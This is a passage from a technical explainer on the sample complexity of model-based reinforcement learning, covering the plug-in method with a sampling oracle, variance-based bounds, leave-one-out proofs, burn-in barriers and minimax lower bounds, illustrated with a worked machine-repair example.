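# Model-based reinforcement learning and optimal sample efficiency: what theory guarantees and where the guarantees stop

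## The problem, the data and the terms

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. It must learn from experience which actions bring the most reward in the long run. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent uses its experience to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state, then uses that estimate to compute a good course of action. Computer games can supply millions of interactions, but experience is often harder to get, as in clinical trials, so much of the theory is about how little experience the agent needs.

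The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has S states and A actions. Taking action a in state s yields a reward r(s,a), which by convention lies between 0 and 1, and moves the agent to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. In problems that run in episodes of exactly H steps, theorists usually drop the discount and let the transition probabilities vary from step to step.

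### A problem small enough to solve by hand

Consider a machine that is either working or broken, with two actions in each state and γ = 0.8.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | run fast | 1 | working ½, broken ½ |
| working | run slowly | 0.6 | working for certain |
| broken | repair | 0 | working ¼, broken ¾ |
| broken | wait | 0 | broken for certain |

A policy π is a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every state. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π for ever:

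V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

A policy's value in a state equals the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, which can be solved without adding up the infinite sum. Under the policy "run slowly, repair when broken", the working machine has V = 0.6 + 0.8V, so V = 3. The broken machine has V = 0.8 (¼ · 3 + ¾ · V), so V = 1.5. The same arithmetic gives 2.5 and 1.25 for the policy "run fast, repair when broken". Running slowly is therefore better, even though it earns less at each step while the machine works.

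The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the value of taking action a first and following π afterwards. Every MDP of this kind has at least one policy that is best from all states at once, and V∗ and Q∗ denote its value function and Q-function. Q∗ satisfies the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q∗(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · max Q∗(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. For the machine, Q∗(working, slowly) = 0.6 + 0.8 · 3 = 3 and Q∗(working, fast) = 1 + 0.8 (½ · 3 + ½ · 1.5) = 2.8. One fast run followed by sensible behaviour costs 0.2.

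Computing a best policy from a table like the one above is called planning. The simplest planning method, value iteration, starts with Q = 0 everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. After one sweep, running fast has the higher value, 1 against 0.6. After two sweeps the actions tie at 1.4, and after three running slowly leads by 1.72 to 1.64 and stays ahead. Each sweep shrinks the largest error in Q by at least the factor γ, so the number of sweeps needed grows with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), and only logarithmically with the desired accuracy. The effective horizon is roughly the number of future steps that matter, or 5 for the machine and 100 when γ = 0.99. It is also the largest value any policy can have, since rewards never exceed 1.

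### With a model and without one

Planning requires the whole table, but a learner doesn't know the last column, the transition probabilities. Theorists commonly assume that the learner does know the rewards, which are only SA numbers and make little difference to the analysis. A model is an estimate of the missing probabilities. The most direct way to use one is the plug-in method, which estimates each probability by its observed frequency and then plans as if the estimates were exact.

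Suppose an operator knows everything about the machine except how often fast running breaks it, tries it ten times, and sees three breakdowns. In a model with breakdown probability 0.3, running fast has the value 3.125, compared with 3 for running slowly, so the operator runs the machine fast and in reality gets 2.5. This mistake requires an estimate below ⅓, which has probability 17 per cent after ten trials and below one in a thousand after a hundred. An estimate of 0.8 would be badly wrong but would do no harm, because the operator would still run the machine slowly. The error in a model and the loss from planning with it are therefore separate quantities, and most of the theory concerns how they are related.

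A model-free method learns values or a policy directly, without the table of probabilities. Q-learning, the best-known example, stores one number Q(s,a) per state-action pair. After each transition it moves that number a fraction α of the way towards r + γ · max Q(s′,a′). Suppose Q(working, fast) is 2, α = 0.1, and the machine is still working after a fast run. If the best action in the working state has an estimated value of 3, the new entry is 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · (1 + 0.8 · 3) = 2.14.

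A model can be reused when the rewards change. If the reward for running slowly fell from 0.6 to 0.4, an operator with a model could replan and switch to running fast without another trial. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) name this flexibility as the notable advantage of the model-based approach. They credit model-free methods with using less memory and adapting on the fly when the environment changes.

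The line between model-based and model-free methods is less clear than the names suggest, and theorists have drawn it by how much memory an algorithm uses. *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl et al., 2006) defines an algorithm as model-free if its storage is always o(S²A), meaning that it becomes a vanishing fraction of S²A as the problem grows. S²A is the size of the full transition table, which holds a probability for every state, action and next state. Strehl et al. admitted that the definition was "somewhat unintuitive" and adopted it because the intuitive one, that model-based methods keep some transition information and model-free methods keep only values, is hard to turn into a strict rule. With a million states and ten actions, the full table has 10¹³ entries and takes 40 terabytes at four bytes each, while a table of Q-values takes 40 megabytes.

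*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) requires a model-free method's memory to stay small however many samples the learner collects. Without this condition, the plug-in method could count as model-free when the learner has seen only a small number N of transitions from each state-action pair. Each pair then has at most N non-zero frequencies, so the learner can store its model in about NSA numbers, far fewer than S²A. As N grows, the stored frequencies can fill the whole table, so the condition classifies the plug-in method as model-based, as expected.

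### Three ways of getting data

The number of samples a learner needs depends heavily on who decides which transitions it sees.

The least restrictive way to collect data is with a sampling oracle, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The literature calls it a "generative model", which can be confusing because the oracle is the source of the data, not the model the learner estimates from it. An operator with an oracle for the machine can simulate a repair a thousand times without risking any damage. Such simulators exist for driving, robots and games. Theorists also assume an oracle where none exists, so that they can study how many samples learning requires separately from the problem of exploration.

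An agent that learns by acting, however, sees transitions only from the state it is in, so it can learn what repairs do only when the machine is broken. The rewards it receives while learning also count, so it has to balance trying uncertain actions (exploration) against using what it already knows (exploitation). Researchers call this setting online reinforcement learning.

In the offline setting, the learner receives a fixed dataset, typically a log of someone else's decisions, and cannot collect more data. If the previous operator always ran a machine slowly, the log contains no information about running it fast, however long the log is.

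An early result in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms* (Kearns and Singh, 1999) connects the oracle with the other settings. Each call to the paper's oracle returns one next state for every state-action pair, so it counts as SA transitions. Kearns and Singh showed that an agent with a fixed exploration policy can gather the equivalent of one call in a number of steps polynomial in τ/ρ. The mixing time τ is the number of steps after which the agent's position hardly depends on where it started, and ρ is the long-run frequency of the state-action pair it visits least. If the policy never tries some action, ρ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. For that case, Kearns and Singh proposed deleting the rarely visited pairs and aiming for the best policy in what remains, an approach that resembles later work on fixed datasets.

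### What counts as learning well

No finite amount of data can identify the best policy with certainty, so the guarantees are for a policy that is nearly best. A policy π is ε-optimal if V^π(s) ≥ V∗(s) − ε for every state s or, in some results, on average over a stated starting distribution. Running the machine fast and repairing it when it breaks has a value 0.5 below the optimum if the machine starts out working and 0.25 below if it starts out broken, so that policy is 0.5-optimal. How close to optimal a given ε is depends on the horizon. An ε of 1 is 1% of the range of values when γ = 0.99, where values can reach 100, but 20% when γ = 0.8, where they can reach only 5.

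The sample complexity of a method is the number of observed transitions it needs to find an ε-optimal policy with high probability, usually written 1 − δ. Some probability of failure δ is unavoidable because unlucky samples can mislead any learner, as three breakdowns in ten misled the operator.

When an agent learns while it acts, the reward it loses along the way also matters, and regret measures this loss. If the agent follows policy π_k in episode k, its regret over K episodes is the sum of the differences V∗ − V^{π_k}, each taken at the episode's starting state. An alternative measure, which Strehl and Li take from Sham Kakade's 2003 work, counts the time steps at which the agent's current policy is not ε-optimal from its current state.

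The measures can rank learners differently. Suppose one learner loses 1 in each of its first 100 episodes and nothing afterwards, while another loses 0.1 in every episode forever. After 1,000 episodes, both have a regret of 100. If we count episodes instead of steps and set ε = 0.05, the first learner has failed 100 times and won't fail again, while the second has failed 1,000 times and will keep failing. With ε = 0.2, the second has never failed. A regret bound still yields a good policy eventually if regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K, because an agent that picks one of its K past policies at random has an average loss equal to the regret divided by K.

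Theorists judge a sample complexity by comparing it with the lowest that any method could achieve. A method is minimax optimal if, up to constant or logarithmic factors, it needs no more samples on the hardest problem in a class than any other method needs on its own hardest problem. This definition concerns only the worst case, so a minimax optimal method can draw more samples than it needs on easier problems. For example, if the learner knew that every action had a deterministic outcome, one sample per state-action pair would be enough, but a minimax optimal method might still draw thousands, nearly all of them unnecessary.

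Many such guarantees of optimality hold only once the learner has a minimum number of samples, called the burn-in. If a bound requires, say, S samples for every state-action pair, the burn-in over all SA pairs is S²A samples, as many as the full transition table has entries. Chen and colleagues report that much of the earlier literature established sharp guarantees only above an enormous burn-in, which left open the case of large problems, where data are scarce relative to the number of states.

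### Must the learner fill the table?

Suppose S = 1,000,000, A = 10 and γ = 0.99. The model has S²A = 10¹³ entries, and a simulator that produced a thousand transitions a second would need more than 300 years to supply that many samples. Kearns and Singh record a common and natural argument for learning values directly, which is that a learner would have to collect that many samples before it could plan well with a model. On this argument, nobody can estimate a distribution over a million next states from a few hundred draws, because nearly all of the estimated probabilities will be zero, and a plan should be no better than the model behind it.

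Early experiments gave some reason to doubt it. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990) presented Dyna, a family of programs that learn a model while acting and apply the same update rule to real transitions and to hypothetical ones drawn from the model. Sutton tested one on a 6-by-9 maze with reward only at the goal, and varied the number of hypothetical steps per real step. With 100 hypothetical steps, the program had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. By the middle of the second trip, the version with no hypothetical steps had learned only the last step before the goal, while the planning version already had a policy for much of the maze. The maze was easy to model because each move had a certain outcome, so trying it once from a square revealed where it led and what reward it gave.

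In a second experiment, Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Of three Dyna programs, only the one that added a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut. The other two kept planning with a model that lacked it, so planning alone did not lead them to it. A follow-up paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991), stated that the models Dyna plans with are often incorrect.

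Kearns and Singh made the first finite-sample comparison, between their "indirect" algorithm, which is the plug-in method with value iteration as the planner, and a version of Q-learning that averages a batch of samples before each update. With γ and δ fixed, the number of oracle calls the indirect algorithm needs grows like log S/ε², and the bound for Q-learning is larger only by a factor of log(1/ε). For fixed ε, each pair therefore needs only about log S samples, and the resulting model has at most that many non-zero entries per pair. They called this model "a terrible approximation" to the true probabilities, but it still yields a near-optimal policy. Their bounds did not track the effective horizon, which matters a great deal at γ = 0.99.

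The question stayed open longer for agents without an oracle. Kakade had shown that any method needs at least about SA steps, but the best proven bounds were about S²A, all for methods that maintained a model. He asked whether learning to act well takes as long as learning the dynamics. In 2006, Strehl and Li answered no with Delayed Q-learning, a model-free algorithm whose bound grows only with SA. Model-based methods then seemed wasteful for agents that have to explore.

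With a sampling oracle, at least, the data requirement grows more slowly with the number of states than the model does. Chen and colleagues explain that the plug-in method needs on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) transitions, up to logarithms, and that no method can do better in the worst case. For the million-state problem and ε = 10, a tenth of the largest possible value, the formula gives 10¹¹ transitions, a hundredth of the number of entries in the model. For ε = 1 it gives 10¹³, which equals the number of entries, but a factor of a million in that figure comes from cubing the effective horizon of 100. Doubling the number of states would double the number of transitions needed but quadruple the number of entries.

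## Estimating a model and planning in it when any state can be sampled

With a sampling oracle, a learner can apply the plug-in method in four steps:

1. For every state-action pair, draw N next states from the oracle, which makes NSA transitions in all.
2. Set P̂(s′|s,a) to the fraction of the N draws from (s,a) that landed in s′.
3. Run value iteration with P̂ in place of P until the Q-values hardly change.
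4. In every state, choose the action with the highest Q-value.

Some papers, such as *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025), call this method "certainty equivalence" because the planner treats the estimated model as certain. Step 3 can also use planners other than value iteration. The guarantee in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020) holds for any planner that finds a near-optimal policy in the model.

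The only number left to choose is N, the number of draws per state-action pair. Over the years, theorists have proved that smaller and smaller values are enough for the same algorithm. For the problem with a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, the most obvious proof gives N = 10¹², a better one 10⁶, and the sharpest 10⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the larger counts in earlier work on model-based methods to the analysis, not to an inherent limitation of the approach.

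### How an error in the model becomes a loss

Let V̂^π be the value of policy π in the model, π∗ the policy that is best in reality, and π̂ the policy that is best in the model. Chi (2023), in the lecture slides *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, splits the loss from following π̂ like this:

loss = (undervaluation of π∗) − (lead of π̂ over π∗) + (overvaluation of π̂).

The lead, V̂^{π̂} − V̂^{π∗}, is never negative because π̂ is optimal in the model. The loss is therefore at most the sum of two evaluation errors: V∗ − V̂^{π∗}, the amount by which the model undervalues the optimal policy, and V̂^{π̂} − V^{π̂}, the amount by which it overvalues the learner's policy. For the operator who saw three breakdowns in ten trials, the model gives running slowly its true value of 3. It values running fast 0.125 higher than that, which is 0.625 more than running fast is truly worth. The loss is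 0 − 0.125 + 0.625 = 0.5.

An exact formula connects each evaluation error to the errors in the transition probabilities:

V̂^π − V^π = γ (I − γP_π)⁻¹ (P̂_π − P_π) V̂^π.

Here P_π is the S-by-S matrix of transition probabilities under π, and P̂_π is its estimate. For each state, (P̂_π − P_π)V̂^π gives the one-step error, which is the model's error in the average value of the next state. The matrix (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so it adds up the discounted one-step errors along the path the agent follows in the real environment. Each of its rows sums to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

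We can check the formula on the machine example again. The operator's model puts 0.2 too much probability on the machine still working after a fast run. In the model, a working machine is worth 3.125 and a broken one 1.5625, so the one-step error is 0.2 · (3.125 − 1.5625) = 0.3125, or 0.25 after one discount. A machine that starts out working and always runs fast makes 2.5 discounted visits to the working state, so the total error is 2.5 · 0.25 = 0.625, as above. A second version of the formula swaps the roles of the model and the true process, using the true values V^π and adding the errors along the model's paths. It also gives 0.625, and theorists use whichever version is easier to bound.

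### An accurate row for every pair

The obvious way to keep the one-step errors small is to make every row of P̂ accurate, a row being the list of next-state probabilities for one state-action pair. Suppose the absolute errors in each row sum to at most η. Since values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), a one-step error is then at most η/(2(1−γ)). Adding up along the path multiplies this by at most another effective horizon, so

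max over s of |V̂^π(s) − V^π(s)| ≤ γη / (2(1−γ)²).

Theorists call this the simulation lemma. It holds for every policy at once, including π̂, so the loss from planning is at most twice the right-hand side.

Making η small takes many draws. After N draws, the absolute errors in a row of S probabilities can add up to about √(S/N). Solving for N gives on the order of S/((1−γ)⁴ε²) draws per pair. For the million-state problem, that is 10¹² draws per pair and 10¹⁹ in all, a million times the number of entries in the table. The error is in fact large when N is much smaller than S, as the estimate √(S/N) implies. If a pair has a million equally likely next states, 10⁴ draws reach about 1 per cent of them, and the absolute errors in the row sum to 1.98, close to the largest possible sum of 2.

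### One average per pair

Value iteration, though, uses each row of the transition matrix only to average the next-state values, and an average of N draws is about as accurate with a million possible next states as with a hundred. If a million next states have values between 0 and 100, the standard error of an average over 10⁴ draws is at most 0.5, however those values are distributed.

To turn this into a bound, compare the true Q∗ with Q̂∗, the optimal Q-function of the model. Both satisfy a Bellman equation with the same rewards. One can get from the first equation to the second by replacing P with P̂ while keeping the values V∗, and then replacing V∗ with the model's optimal values V̂∗. The second replacement changes an average of values by no more than the largest change in any single value. With ‖·‖ for the largest absolute entry,

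‖Q∗ − Q̂∗‖ ≤ γ‖(P − P̂)V∗‖ + γ‖Q∗ − Q̂∗‖,

and therefore

‖Q∗ − Q̂∗‖ ≤ γ/(1−γ) · ‖(P − P̂)V∗‖.

Only one vector, V∗, now appears beside the estimation error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws from a known range can stray from its mean. Applied to all SA pairs together, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖(P − P̂)V∗‖ ≤ 1/(1−γ) · √( log(2SA/δ) / (2N) ).

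So estimating Q∗ to within ε takes on the order of log(SA/δ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) draws per pair. The number of states appears only in the logarithm, as in Kearns and Singh's comparison, but the effective horizon is now explicit. In the example, the formula without its logarithm gives 10⁶ draws per pair. Including the logarithm and the constant raises that to about 10⁷ if the learner may fail 5 per cent of the time.

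Hoeffding's inequality requires that the function being averaged be chosen independently of the draws. V∗ meets this condition because it is determined by the environment, whatever samples the oracle returns.

### Variance along a path

Hoeffding's inequality also allows for the worst possible spread, with half of the next-state values at 0 and half at 1/(1−γ). That spread can occur at one step of a path but not at every step, because after a transition to a state worth 0 or 1/(1−γ), later transitions can change the value only a little.

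Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) made this precise in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. In place of Hoeffding's inequality they used Bernstein's, under which the error of an average is roughly √(variance/N), plus a remainder that shrinks like 1/N. They then needed to know how these standard deviations add up along a path. Let Σ^π(s) be the variance of the total discounted reward when an agent starts in s and follows π. It satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

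Σ^π = γ² Var(V^π) + γ² P_π Σ^π,

where Var(V^π) is the variance of the next state's value. The variance of the whole return is the variance from the next transition plus, with a discount, whatever variance remains after it. The return lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so its variance can't exceed 1/(1−γ)², and this caps the sum of all the one-step variances along the path.

The rest is the inequality between an average of square roots and the square root of an average. In the version of Agarwal and colleagues,

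‖(I − γP_π)⁻¹ √Var(V^π)‖ ≤ √( 2/(1−γ)³ ).

Bounding each standard deviation separately by 1/(1−γ) and adding would give 1/(1−γ)², which is larger by a factor of order √(1/(1−γ)). Because N scales with the square of the bound, avoiding this factor reduces N by one effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), to the order of 1/((1−γ)³ε²).

At γ = 0.99 the return lies between 0 and 100, so its standard deviation is at most 50. If the standard deviation were 50 at every step, the variances would add up to about fifty times the return's maximum variance. Spreading that maximum evenly over the path gives a standard deviation of about 7 per step. With 10⁴ draws per pair, the one-step error is then around 0.07 instead of 0.5. This reduces the error summed over an effective horizon of 100 from around 50 to around 7, which is low enough for a useful guarantee at ε = 10.

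Before this, the best proof for the plug-in method had a fourth power of the effective horizon, and the best lower bound had only a second power. Azar and colleagues moved both to the third power, so for estimating Q∗ no method can do better in the worst case except by constant factors. They also gave explicit constants, which few papers in this area do. For any ε below 1, a total of

68 · SA/((1−γ)³ε²) · log(12SA/δ)

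transitions is enough. With ten million pairs and δ = 0.05, the constant and the logarithm together multiply the simple formula by almost 1,500. For ε close to 1 in the million-state problem, the theorem requires 1.5 billion draws per pair, and the table has only a million entries per pair. On those constants, and with a logarithm that grows slightly as states are added, the samples would become fewer than the entries only for problems with more than about 2 billion states.

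### The policy depends on the data

A policy derived from a Q-function can have a larger error than the Q-function itself. Chi quotes a 1994 result by Singh and Yee that if every Q-value is within e of the truth, the policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state can lose as much as 2e/(1−γ), because the agent can repeat a small mistake at every step. The machine's operator loses 0.2 by running it fast once, but 0.5 by running it fast every time. To guarantee ε = 10 at γ = 0.99 with this bound, the learner would need Q-values accurate to 0.05. This would raise the number of draws per pair from 10⁴ to 4 · 10⁸, and the power of the effective horizon in that number from three to five.

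Theorists avoid the amplification by bounding the two evaluation errors directly. The error for π∗ is easy to bound because π∗, like V∗, does not depend on the draws, so the variance argument applies unchanged.

The one for π̂ is harder, because the learner chose π̂ using the draws. An action with lucky draws looks better than it is, and the planner is more likely to pick it. Suppose a state has 1,000 equally good actions and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The estimate for any action chosen in advance is right on average, but the highest of the 1,000 estimates is on average about 3.2 too high. In a long problem, this can happen in every state.

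The standard remedy is to prove that the model is accurate for all policies at once, so that it no longer matters which one the learner picks. But there are A^S deterministic policies, and covering them all puts the logarithm of that number, S log A, into the bound, which brings back the factor S. With a million states and ten actions, this logarithm is 2.3 million, while the logarithm of the number of state-action pairs is only 16. In the 2013 journal version of their paper, Azar and colleagues gave a more careful argument with a sample complexity linear in S, but it holds only when ε is at most 1/√((1−γ)S). For the million-state problem with values as high as 100, ε must be 0.01 or less.

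### Leaving out one state at a time

Agarwal and colleagues avoid comparing all the policies by applying the exact formula for evaluation errors to π̂. The value of π̂ in the model is V̂∗, so the formula contains only the one-step errors (P̂ − P)V̂∗. These again involve a single vector instead of A^S of them. But V̂∗ depends on all the draws, including those from the row whose error it multiplies. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities both require the vector to be independent of that row's draws, so neither applies.

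The solution is to build a second model, used only in the proof, that ignores the draws from one state s. In this model s is absorbing, meaning that every action in s leaves the agent there forever. Each step in s gives a reward of (1−γ)u, where u is a chosen number, so the value of s is u. The rows of all other states are unchanged. The optimal values of the second model don't depend on the draws from s, so Bernstein's inequality applies to the errors in the rows of s multiplied by these values.

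If u equals V̂∗(s), the second model has the same optimal values as the first in every state, because the Bellman equation in s becomes (1−γ)u + γu = u and is unchanged elsewhere. In the operator's model, for example, the working machine is worth 3.125 and the broken one 1.5625. Suppose we discard the ten trials and replace the working state with one that pays 0.2 · 3.125 = 0.625 at every step forever. The value of the broken machine then solves V = 0.8 (¼ · 3.125 + ¾ · V), which again gives 1.5625. The ten trials therefore affect the values in the second model only through the number 3.125.

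That number still depends on the draws, so the proof can't set u to it and must cover every possible value. In Chen and colleagues' version, u runs over a grid of N + 1 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1/(1−γ). With N = 10⁴ and γ = 0.99, these are the 10,001 values 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 100. The grid is the same whatever the oracle returns, so Bernstein's inequality holds at each grid point, and it holds at all of them together if each is allowed a slightly smaller failure probability. Changing u by some amount changes the optimal values by at most that amount, so one of the 10,001 second models has optimal values within 0.01 of V̂∗, and the bound carries over to V̂∗ with a negligible correction.

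A grid over one number replaces a search over A^S policies. The logarithm grows from log(SA) to log(SAN), or from 16 to 25 in the example. Statisticians had already used this device, called leave-one-out analysis, for other problems with more unknowns than data.

When an episode has H steps and the transition probabilities differ at each step, the planner works backwards from the last step, so the values it uses at step h come only from draws for later steps and are independent of the draws for step h. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that planning in the estimated model without modification needs on the order of H³/ε² draws for each combination of state, action and step, for any ε up to H. The learner has to estimate a separate table for each of the H steps, so with S states and A actions the total is on the order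 of SAH⁴/ε².

### The sample-size barrier

All these results for discounted problems have the same leading term, SA/((1−γ)³ε²), but they differ in the burn-in. The table gives the burn-in as a total number of samples and omits constants and logarithms. The last column is for the million-state problem.

| Result | Burn-in | Largest ε covered | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, 2013 journal version | S²A/(1−γ)² | 1/√((1−γ)S) | 10¹⁷ samples, ε ≤ 0.01 |
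| Agarwal and colleagues | SA/(1−γ)² | 1/√(1−γ) | 10¹¹ samples, ε ≤ 10 |
| Li and colleagues, with perturbed rewards | SA/(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ) | 10⁹ samples, ε ≤ 100 |
| Zurek and Chen, without perturbation | SA/(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ) | 10⁹ samples, ε ≤ 100 |
| Chen and colleagues, simpler proof | SA/(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ) | 10⁹ samples, ε ≤ 100 |

Reducing the burn-in below SA/(1−γ) would not be useful. With fewer than about 1/(1−γ) draws per state-action pair, the formula only gives an ε above 1/(1−γ), which every policy achieves.

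Li and colleagues trace the barrier at SA/(1−γ)² to one step in the proof of Agarwal and colleagues. After the leave-one-out argument, Bernstein's inequality contains the variance of the model's values V̂∗, while the cap on accumulated variance applies to the true values of a policy. Agarwal and colleagues pass from one to the other and add the difference as an error. If e is the evaluation error for π̂, this produces an inequality of the form

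e ≤ a + c·e, with c of order √(log/N)/(1−γ).

The guarantee is useful only if c is below 1, which requires more than 1/(1−γ)² draws per pair. At γ = 0.99, the theory gave no useful guarantee for between 100 and 10,000 draws per pair, although no lower bound ruled out learning a decent policy from that many.

Li and colleagues got below the barrier by expanding the error further. Chen and colleagues present the idea as a recursion for a single policy fixed in advance. The proof must sum the standard deviations √Var(V^π) along the model's paths, but the cap on variance holds along the true paths. The difference between the sums along the two sets of paths is an evaluation error in a problem where the reward in each state is √Var(V^π). The exact formula therefore applies to it too, and leaves a new difference of the same kind. Each round multiplies the remainder by a factor of order √(log/((1−γ)N)),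 which is below 1 once N is a modest multiple of log/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, six rounds are enough.

To analyse the policy that the planner chooses, Li and colleagues applied their leave-one-out argument to the policy itself as well as its values. A policy can be unstable even when its values are stable, because a tiny change in u can switch the choice between two almost tied actions. They therefore broke ties by adding a small random amount to every reward before planning. In their main theorem, this amount is at most a constant times (1−γ)ε/(SA)⁵. For the million-state problem with ε = 10, that is of order 10⁻³⁶, which ordinary double-precision arithmetic would round away. They note that the theorem also holds with SA in place of (SA)⁵, which gives about 10⁻⁸. They also analysed a planner that leaves the rewards unchanged. In each state, it goes through a list of actions and takes the first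 one whose Q-value is within a small random margin of the best.

*The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) proved the bound for the full range of ε with the original rewards, so the method doesn't need even this slight change. The logarithm in the new bound is cubed. In the running example the logarithm is about 33, and its cube is about 36,000. But the bound improves on the worst case when values don't differ much between states, because it replaces one factor of 1/(1−γ) with the gap between the highest and lowest values, in reality and in the model. For the machine with γ = 0.99, values could in principle range from 0 to 100, but under the best policy the working and broken states differ by only 2.3, because a repair takes four steps on average and the operator loses 0.6 in each. When an agent can recover from any bad state fairly quickly, as here,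 the number of samples grows with the square of the effective horizon instead of the cube.

Chen and colleagues' proof, published in November 2026, needs neither the perturbation nor the long expansion. They bound the variance of V̂∗ directly, and the error then appears on the right-hand side under a square root:

e ≤ a + √(b·e) ≤ a + b/2 + e/2.

The second inequality holds for any positive numbers, so subtracting e/2 from both sides always gives e ≤ 2a + b, without a condition like c < 1. The term b is of order log/((1−γ)²N) and a is of order √(log/((1−γ)³N)), so b is smaller than a once N exceeds about log/(1−γ).

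### A good policy from a bad model

For the million-state problem with ε = 10, the leading term gives 1/((1−γ)³ε²) = 10⁶/100 = 10⁴ draws per pair, for a total of 10¹¹, a hundredth of the number of entries in the table. At a thousand transitions a second, the sampling would take about three years, and the learner can store the model as a list of sampled next states in 400 gigabytes. Planning then requires computation but no more samples. Chen and colleagues show that a policy within 1/(N(1−γ)) of the best in the model, here 0.01, still satisfies the guarantee, and value iteration reaches that accuracy in about 1,450 sweeps.

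These figures omit constants and logarithms, which matter at this size. The example lies exactly at the barrier in the proof of Agarwal and colleagues, and with δ = 0.05 their condition c < 1 requires about two million draws per pair. That is twice the number of entries per pair, so their proof does not establish the saving for this problem. It would begin to establish a saving at ten million states, because the condition hardly changes while the number of entries per pair grows tenfold. A proof's constants are upper limits, so the method may well need fewer samples, but the proof firmly supports only the claim that the number of samples grows more slowly with S than the table does. Theorists were still working on the constants in November 2026.

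With 10⁴ draws per pair, nearly all of each row's million probabilities may be estimated as zero. The plan can still be good because it depends on each row only through the average of one set of next-state values. Errors that cancel in that average don't affect the plan. The model also doesn't need to include rare transitions. A next state with probability one in a million will most likely not appear in 10⁴ draws, but values lie between 0 and 100, so omitting it shifts the average by at most 0.0001, which adds up to at most 0.01 over an effective horizon of 100.

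That last step relies on the convention that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the penalty for a rare accident were a million times as large as an ordinary reward, rescaling the rewards to fit this range would shrink the everyday differences between policies to almost nothing. Detecting those differences would require a very small ε, and therefore an enormous number of samples.

The guarantee also assumes that the rewards were fixed before sampling. To cover a hundred reward functions chosen in advance, one can divide the failure probability among them, which adds only log 100 to the logarithm. If someone picks the rewards after inspecting the data, this argument fails because the values being averaged depend on the samples. The simulation lemma still applies, since an accurate row gives accurate averages for any values, but its bound includes the extra factor of S.

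## The fewest samples any method needs, and which methods reach it

The plug-in method finds an ε-optimal policy with about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) transitions. To show that no possible method can do much better, theorists construct environments that produce nearly the same data but have different values. A learner that can't tell which environment its data came from will often be wrong in at least one of them.

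### Two machines that look alike

In the simplest version, which Chen and colleagues work through, the learner has no decisions to make. A machine gives a reward of 1 per step while it works. It keeps working after each step with probability p, and once it breaks, it stays broken and gives no reward. The value of a working machine satisfies V = 1 + γpV, so V = 1/(1−γp). The learner samples N next states from the working state and must estimate V to within ε.

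Now take two such machines, with

p₀ = (4γ−1)/(3γ) and p₁ = p₀ + 32(1−γ)²ε/(9γ²).

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this gives:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of still working after a step | 0.9630 | 0.9674 |
| Value | 7.50 | 7.73 |
| Expected breakdowns in 300 draws | 11.1 | 9.8 |

The two values differ by more than 2ε = 0.2, so no single number is within 0.1 of both. An accurate estimate is at most 7.60 for machine A and at least 7.63 for machine B, so checking whether it exceeds 7.60 would identify the machine. But the only useful information in the data is the number of breakdowns. In 300 draws, that number has a standard deviation of about 3, while its expected value differs by only 1.3 between the machines.

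The proof measures this overlap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence that data from machine B provide against machine A. Evidence from independent draws adds up, and for N draws the total is at most

β = N(p₁−p₀)² / (p₀(1−p₀)).

For any test the learner uses, the probability of error is at least (1 − √(β/2))/2 on at least one of the machines. With 300 draws, β is 0.16, so this probability is at least 35 per cent.

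Chen and colleagues choose constants that work for every γ from ⅔ upwards and every ε below 1/(32(1−γ)). If

N ≤ 0.003/((1−γ)³ε²),

every estimator misses the true value by more than ε with probability above 10 per cent on at least one machine. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 300.

The true requirement is much higher. Telling these two machines apart with a 10 per cent chance of error takes about 11,000 draws, by the normal approximation. The plug-in method, which estimates p by the observed frequency and computes 1/(1−γp), needs about 25,000 draws to be within 0.1 of the true value 90 per cent of the time. On this problem, the plug-in method therefore needs at most about twice as many draws as the best possible method.

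The plug-in estimate also shows where the third power of the effective horizon comes from. Its standard error is about

γV² · √(p(1−p)/N).

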